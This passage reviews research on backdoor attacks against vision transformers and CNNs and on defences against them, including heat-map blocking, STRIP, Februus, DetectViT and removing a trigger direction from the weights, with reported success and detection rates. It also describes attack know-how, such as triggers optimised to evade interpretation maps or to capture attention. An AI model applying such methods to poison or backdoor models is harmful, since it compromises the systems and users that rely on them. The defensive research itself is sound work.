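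By the group's estimate, the defence also doubles the time needed for each prediction, because the model has to process the image twice. The estimate leaves out the time needed to compute the gradients for the heat map, which require a backward pass through the network.

When the trigger is spread over the whole image, there is no single spot to cover. Against WaNet's warp, covering the region chosen by the heat map lowered the success rate on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%. Covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%, so the heat map contributed less than four points. Against the blended "Hello Kitty" pattern, the rate fell from 86.0% to 65.2%, according to the supplement. That is a surprisingly large drop for a square covering under 2% of the picture, but it is hard to attribute to the heat map without a random baseline.

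An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to keep the trigger out of the heat map. Two members of the group had already shown something similar with adversarial patches, which an attacker optimises to fool a normally trained model, in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018). On VGG19, a CNN, an ordinary patch covering 8% of the image received 76% of the heat in the Grad-CAM map. Patches optimised to fool the map as well received only 6.8% of the heat and still produced the attacker's chosen class 77.9% of the time, compared with almost 100% for ordinary patches. The transformer study's triggers are random squares that were not designed to avoid a heat map, so its results show how blocking performs against an attacker who isn't expecting it.

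### Comparison with the STRIP detector

The group compared its approach with STRIP, a detector from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019). STRIP blends other pictures into the incoming image and checks how much the predictions vary. The prediction for an ordinary image changes with the picture blended in, but a trigger tends to keep it at the target class. STRIP therefore treats low entropy, meaning predictions that hardly vary, as a sign of an attack.

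Subramanya and colleagues blended 100 random clean images into each test image, for both BadNets and hidden triggers. Triggered and clean images had average entropies too similar to separate them reliably, especially on ResMLP and the ResNets. They concluded that entropy isn't a good signal on a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

STRIP's poor result may have more to do with the type of attack and the choice of test images than with the dataset. STRIP relies on a trigger that works on any image, but these backdoors are meant to work only on images of one source class. Blending in a picture of something else makes the image look less like the source class and could weaken the backdoor. The group also averaged over all triggered source images, including the many on which the attack had failed. The comparison shows that STRIP is a poor fit for this kind of attack, but gives little evidence of how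 it would do on ImageNet against the kind Gao and colleagues designed it to detect.

### Is the architecture responsible?

The group tried two other heat-map methods, Score-CAM and FullGrad, on ResNet18. Blocking didn't reduce the attack success rate, which was 42.2% with Score-CAM and 43.2% with FullGrad, compared with 41.8% without a defence. The group concludes in the preprint that CNNs cannot localise the trigger "due to the architecture, rather than the explanation algorithms", and repeats this in the 2024 supplement.

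That is too strong a conclusion from one CNN and one type of attack, and earlier research contradicts it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find suspicious regions in images given to CNNs. It pastes each region onto clean images and raises an alarm if this changes many of the predictions. It detected 99.2% of successful attacks on a VGG16 face recogniser and 85% of those on a backdoored road-sign detector.

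*Februus*, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), is even closer to the blocking defence. It uses Grad-CAM to find the influential region, cuts it out, and fills the gap using a generative network. One test used ResNet18, the architecture on which the group's maps failed, with a trigger of nearly the same size (32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image). The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.12%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.4 points. Without the repainting, accuracy could fall by as much as 10%, so repainting might also reduce the accuracy lost with the transformer defence.

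These backdoors were easier to find because the trigger was visible in the training images, the attacker controlled all of training, and in most tests the trigger worked on images of any class. When the Februus researchers restricted a backdoor to certain source classes in a face recogniser, their defence still lowered its success rate from 98.0% to 15.2%.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) also measured overlap directly on ImageNet. In *What Do You See?*, they backdoored CNNs with visible triggers and compared the triggers with boxes drawn around the salient part of each heat map. With Grad-CAM on ResNet50 and a trigger in the corner, the IoU was 0.16 for a trigger 20 pixels wide, 0.59 for 40 pixels and 0.74 for 60 pixels. The group measured 0.039 on the same architecture with a 30-pixel trigger. The boxes differ from the group's fixed squares, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a trigger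 can clearly be located from a ResNet50's heat map. On VGG16, Lin and colleagues' values of 0.17 to 0.42 are closer to the group's 0.19.

In the 2024 paper, the group acknowledges that heat maps had already worked for CNNs attacked with BadNets, citing SentiNet and Februus. The group does not claim that the highlighting method is new, but still calls the effect an inherent property of transformers.

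The hidden-trigger attack may explain why the ResNet maps fail. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that when a network averages its last feature maps, as a ResNet does, Grad-CAM displays what each position adds to the score. The method is therefore unlikely to be at fault. But the poisoned iPod pictures are made to match the averaged features of a whole mountain bike picture with a trigger on it. Training on them can link both the bike's features and the trigger's to "iPod", and the map for "iPod" would then highlight the bike. In one of the preprint's ResNet50 examples, the map highlights the trigger, but less strongly than the main object. SentiNet handles this kind of overlap by also making maps for other plausible classes and subtracting the regions that they share with the map for the predicted class.

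Attention could still make a difference. If the class token takes most of its information from the trigger's patches, the features contain less of the bike, and training has less reason to link the bike to the target class. PatchConv fits this idea, since blocking worked on it even though it uses attention only at the end. Convolution evidently doesn't erase the trigger's location, and how a model combines its patches at the end may matter more than whether it is a transformer.

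The different heat-map methods remain a problem for the comparison. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), rollout reflects how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based methods do. GradRollout partly keeps this advantage, so it may have suited the transformers better than Grad-CAM suited VGG16, for which it is only an approximation. A fairer test would use one method for all the models. Occlusion, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues tested, works with any classifier because it covers each part of the image in turn and records how the prediction changes. With occlusion, the group could also have included ResMLP, which they left out because they knew of no reliable heat-map method for that architecture.

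## How later research bears on the findings

### Who was first

In the preprint, Subramanya and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to show that backdoor attacks work on vision transformers. They described DBIA, an attack Lv, Ma and colleagues posted in November 2021, as concurrent work with a different threat model (different assumptions about what the attacker can do).

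The DBIA attacker starts with a trained transformer and has no access to its training data. The attacker optimises a trigger to draw as much of the model's attention as possible, adds it to images from a substitute dataset, and fine-tunes the model on them. In the group's main experiments, the attacker only contributes poisoned images and the victim does the training. DBIA had been public for seven months when the group's paper appeared, so at best the group was the first to show that data poisoning could put a backdoor into a vision transformer.

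The preprint appeared only eight days before Doan and colleagues posted their own study of backdoored transformers, which they had first submitted to a conference in November 2021.

The group soon dropped the claim, which appears in neither the abstract of *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?* nor that of the 2024 paper. In the 2024 paper, Subramanya and colleagues discuss both DBIA and the study by Doan's team, and say their work differs from the Doan study in using a larger dataset and more architectures.

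### Are transformers more vulnerable than CNNs?

Doan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on three smaller datasets, poisoning fewer than 10% of the training images. BadNets succeeded 96.5% to 98.5% of the time on ViT, one to two percentage points more than on the best CNN for each dataset. WaNet succeeded more than 98% of the time on every model. Because these rates are so close to 100%, they can show only small differences between architectures. WaNet was much less successful in the tests by Saha's group, which used frozen features and far fewer poisoned images.

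A more informative comparison appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, tested two CNNs and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with a training recipe that needs less data. They poisoned 10% of ImageNet's training images and fine-tuned each model for one pass over the data. One kind of trigger was a white square. The other was a "Hello Kitty" picture blended over the whole image, with an opacity of 2% or 4% in training and 20% in the tests. These are the success rates (%):

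| Model | 16-pixel square, on the patch grid | 16-pixel square, off the grid | 32-pixel square, on the grid | Blended, 2% | Blended, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 99.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 96.3 | 91.1 | 97.5 | 21.2 | 91.5 |
| DeiT-Small | 96.3 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 21.6 | 94.8 |

Yuan and colleagues found that a square trigger that exactly fills one patch works better on the transformers than on the CNNs. When they moved it by 8 pixels in each direction, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches, the success rate fell by two to five percentage points on the transformers but not on the CNNs, and the gap disappeared. The transformers' weakness may therefore be specific to triggers that fill whole patches. The results of Saha and colleagues are consistent with this, because their 30-pixel square, placed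 at random, covers at least one whole patch almost nine times out of ten.

The blended picture reverses the order. It hardly worked on the transformers at 2% opacity, and at 4% its success rate was still four to eight points lower on them than on the CNNs. In the group's study, by contrast, WaNet's warp succeeded more often on ViT-Base than on any of the CNNs. Neither type of model seems consistently more vulnerable to triggers that cover the whole image.

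The amounts of poisoned data and training can matter far more than the architecture. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images instead of 2%, the white square's success rate on DeiT-Tiny fell from 94.2% to 0.02%. One percent of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, yet the group reached a 69.6% success rate on ViT-Base with only 600 BadNets images, probably because it trained for ten passes instead of one and used a learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) a hundred times as high.

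Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) wrote in *TrojViT* that attacks carried over from CNNs give both low clean accuracy and a low success rate on transformers. This seems to contradict these findings, but they were referring to attacks that alter a few hundred weights of a finished model without poisoning any training data. They tried two such attacks, both designed for CNNs, on DeiT-Small. Both succeeded about 95% of the time, but they lowered clean accuracy from 79.5% to 69.0% and 70.5%.

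Even these attacks worked on a transformer, but their main weakness was that the owner would notice the lost accuracy. With data poisoning, the victim trains on mostly clean images, which keeps accuracy up, so we can learn little from the result about BadNets or hidden triggers.

### The "BAVT" label

Zheng and colleagues list the preprint as "BAVT" in their comparison and give it a success rate of 61.40% on DeiT-Small. This is exactly the preprint's average for the hidden-trigger attack on ViT-Base, a different model, so they may have copied the number instead of measuring it. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) also compare their attack with BAVT and other attacks on transformers.

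The label is misleading because the preprint applies two existing attacks to new models rather than introducing a new one. It proposes the blocking defence.

Zheng and colleagues argue that this defence can't stop their attack, which uses a trigger made of several separate pieces, and that it lowers clean accuracy by more than 5%. They don't report the attack's success rate against the defence, so it is unclear how often the attack would still succeed.

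### Defences against spread-out triggers

Blocking did little against WaNet's spread-out trigger. Doan and colleagues proposed a defence that uses no heat map. It classifies an image many times, each time after randomly removing or shuffling some of its patches, and counts how often the prediction changes.

Removing a few patches usually has little effect on a transformer's prediction for a clean image, but it often stops a small trigger from working, so a prediction that changes often is a sign of a patch trigger. Shuffling the patches breaks up the object in a clean image, which tends to change the prediction. A blended trigger mostly survives shuffling and keeps the prediction at the target class, so an unchanged prediction is a sign of a blended trigger. Doan and colleagues did not see these differences in CNNs.

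Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, cite this defence and the group's 2024 paper. They judge that both look for unusual attention patterns and work well only against patch triggers. They add that other researchers have since designed attacks to avoid attention-based detection.

For the blocking defence, the judgement is consistent with the group's own WaNet result. It is less fair to Doan and colleagues, whose method doesn't inspect attention and includes a test specifically for blended triggers. The judgement comes from a review of earlier work rather than a new test.

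### Removing a backdoor from the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues' own experiment looks for the backdoor inside the model. Every layer of a transformer adds something to each token's list of numbers. If we think of the list as a point in space, the trigger might always push the point in roughly the same direction. To find that direction, they compared images with and without the trigger, and then removed it from the model's weights:

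$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(\tilde{x}_i)-h(x_i)\big), \qquad W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

- $x_i$ is a clean image and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same image with the trigger.
- $h$ gives the model's activations at a chosen layer, so $r$ is the average change that the trigger causes there.
- $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.
- $W$ is a weight matrix that produces a layer's output, and $W'$ is its replacement.

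For any input $v$, the new output $W'v$ is the old output minus the part that points along $\hat{r}$, so the layer can no longer add anything in the trigger's direction. Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to the initial embedding and to the output of every attention and feed-forward layer.

They tested it on 33 backdoored transformers, mostly from a public benchmark, with several kinds of trigger and three datasets of small images. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models' accuracy on triggered images rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. Only the blended pattern on one dataset, CIFAR-100, still succeeded more than 5% of the time.

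Unlike blocking, this also works for triggers that cover the whole image, and it barely reduces accuracy. But finding the direction requires knowledge of the trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. Karayalçin and colleagues say they do not intend it as a defence. All the attacks they tested use mislabelled images that show the trigger, so we can't tell from the experiment whether hidden triggers leave a similar direction.

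The experiment offers a possible reason why heat maps work better for squares. Information about a warp or another faint trigger reached the class token in earlier layers than information about a fixed pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a faint trigger in each token separately. In that case, a heat map has no single source to highlight, whereas the evidence for a square comes from only a few patches.

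They also tried to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger or using any images. Their method checks whether the weights of the early layers are unusually well aligned with the output for one class. It detected WaNet easily but failed completely on patch triggers, so its strengths are roughly the opposite of the blocking defence's.

### Comparing attention heads

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about attention. It doesn't cite the group's work, so its results are an independent check on whether triggers capture a transformer's attention.

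On a clean image, the attention heads in a layer tend to give weight to different regions, and they concentrate it to a similar degree. A trigger can disturb both patterns, and Huang and colleagues measure each disturbance with a score:

$$c = \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\frac{a_h\cdot a_{h'}}{\|a_h\|\,\|a_{h'}\|}, \qquad v = \operatorname{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_i a_{h,i}\log a_{h,i}\Big)$$

- $H$ is the number of heads in the layer.
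- $a_h$ lists the weights that the class token gives to the patches in head $h$, scaled to add up to 1.
- $c$ is the average similarity between two heads. It is high when all the heads put their weight on the same region.
- The sum inside $v$ is the entropy of one head's weights, which is low if the head concentrates on a few patches. $v$ is high when some heads are much more concentrated than others.

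The detector takes each score's highest value across all layers and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. Each threshold is three standard deviations above the average for a set of clean images. By default, Huang and colleagues used 128 such images from an unrelated dataset.

They tested four main attacks. BadViT is an attack by Yuan and colleagues with an optimised patch trigger, and TrojViT uses several such patches. BadCLIP puts a patch trigger into CLIP, a model that matches images with text. BadVision blends a pattern over the whole image to attack LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. The table shows the share of triggered images detected and the share of clean images wrongly flagged (%):

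| Attack | Trigger | Overlap only | Variance only | Both scores | False alarms, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| TrojViT | Several patches | 90.4 | 44.2 | 90.8 | 5.9 |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| BadVision | Blended | 0.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 3.0 |

Overlap between heads detects nearly all the patch triggers but none of the blended ones. Variance in concentration detects 96% of the blended ones, although that figure comes from a single attack and 100 triggered images. In a further test, the full detector found 99.1% of images with a different blended trigger. However, the variance score also accounted for nearly all the detections of DRUPE, another attack with a patch trigger.

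In the same tests, Doan and colleagues' defence detected 87% to 91% of triggered images for the three patch attacks in the table, but it also flagged 18% to 27% of clean images.

The overlap results support the group's explanation that a few patches can dominate a transformer's prediction. However, the patch triggers in the table are all optimised, and BadViT and TrojViT design theirs specifically to attract attention. The group's triggers are just squares of random colours.

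A second difference is that only the last layer is new in the group's main experiments, so the attention weights are the same as in the clean model. DetectViT could flag a triggered image in these experiments only if an ordinary pretrained transformer already gave the square unusual weight. This can happen with an optimised trigger. Huang and colleagues' version of TrojViT changes only the final classification stage, yet the overlap score still detected 90.4% of the triggered images. For plain squares, the evidence is mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' attention maps, a white square drew much more attention if it filled a patch, but not if it was not aligned with the patch grid. GradRollout has an advantage here because it also uses the gradient of the class score, which depends on the retrained layer.

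DetectViT adds almost no computing time because it uses attention weights the model already calculates, while blocking requires a second prediction for every image. But DetectViT only detects attacks, whereas blocking often also recovers the correct label.

### The risks and benefits of publishing

In the preprint's statement on societal impact, Subramanya and colleagues weigh the benefit of making the vulnerability known against the risk that attackers could use their findings. The risk from this study seems small, because both of its attacks were already public and its main new proposal was a defence. The 2024 paper contains no such statement, but the group says it hopes the results will encourage research into which parts of an architecture affect robustness to backdoors.
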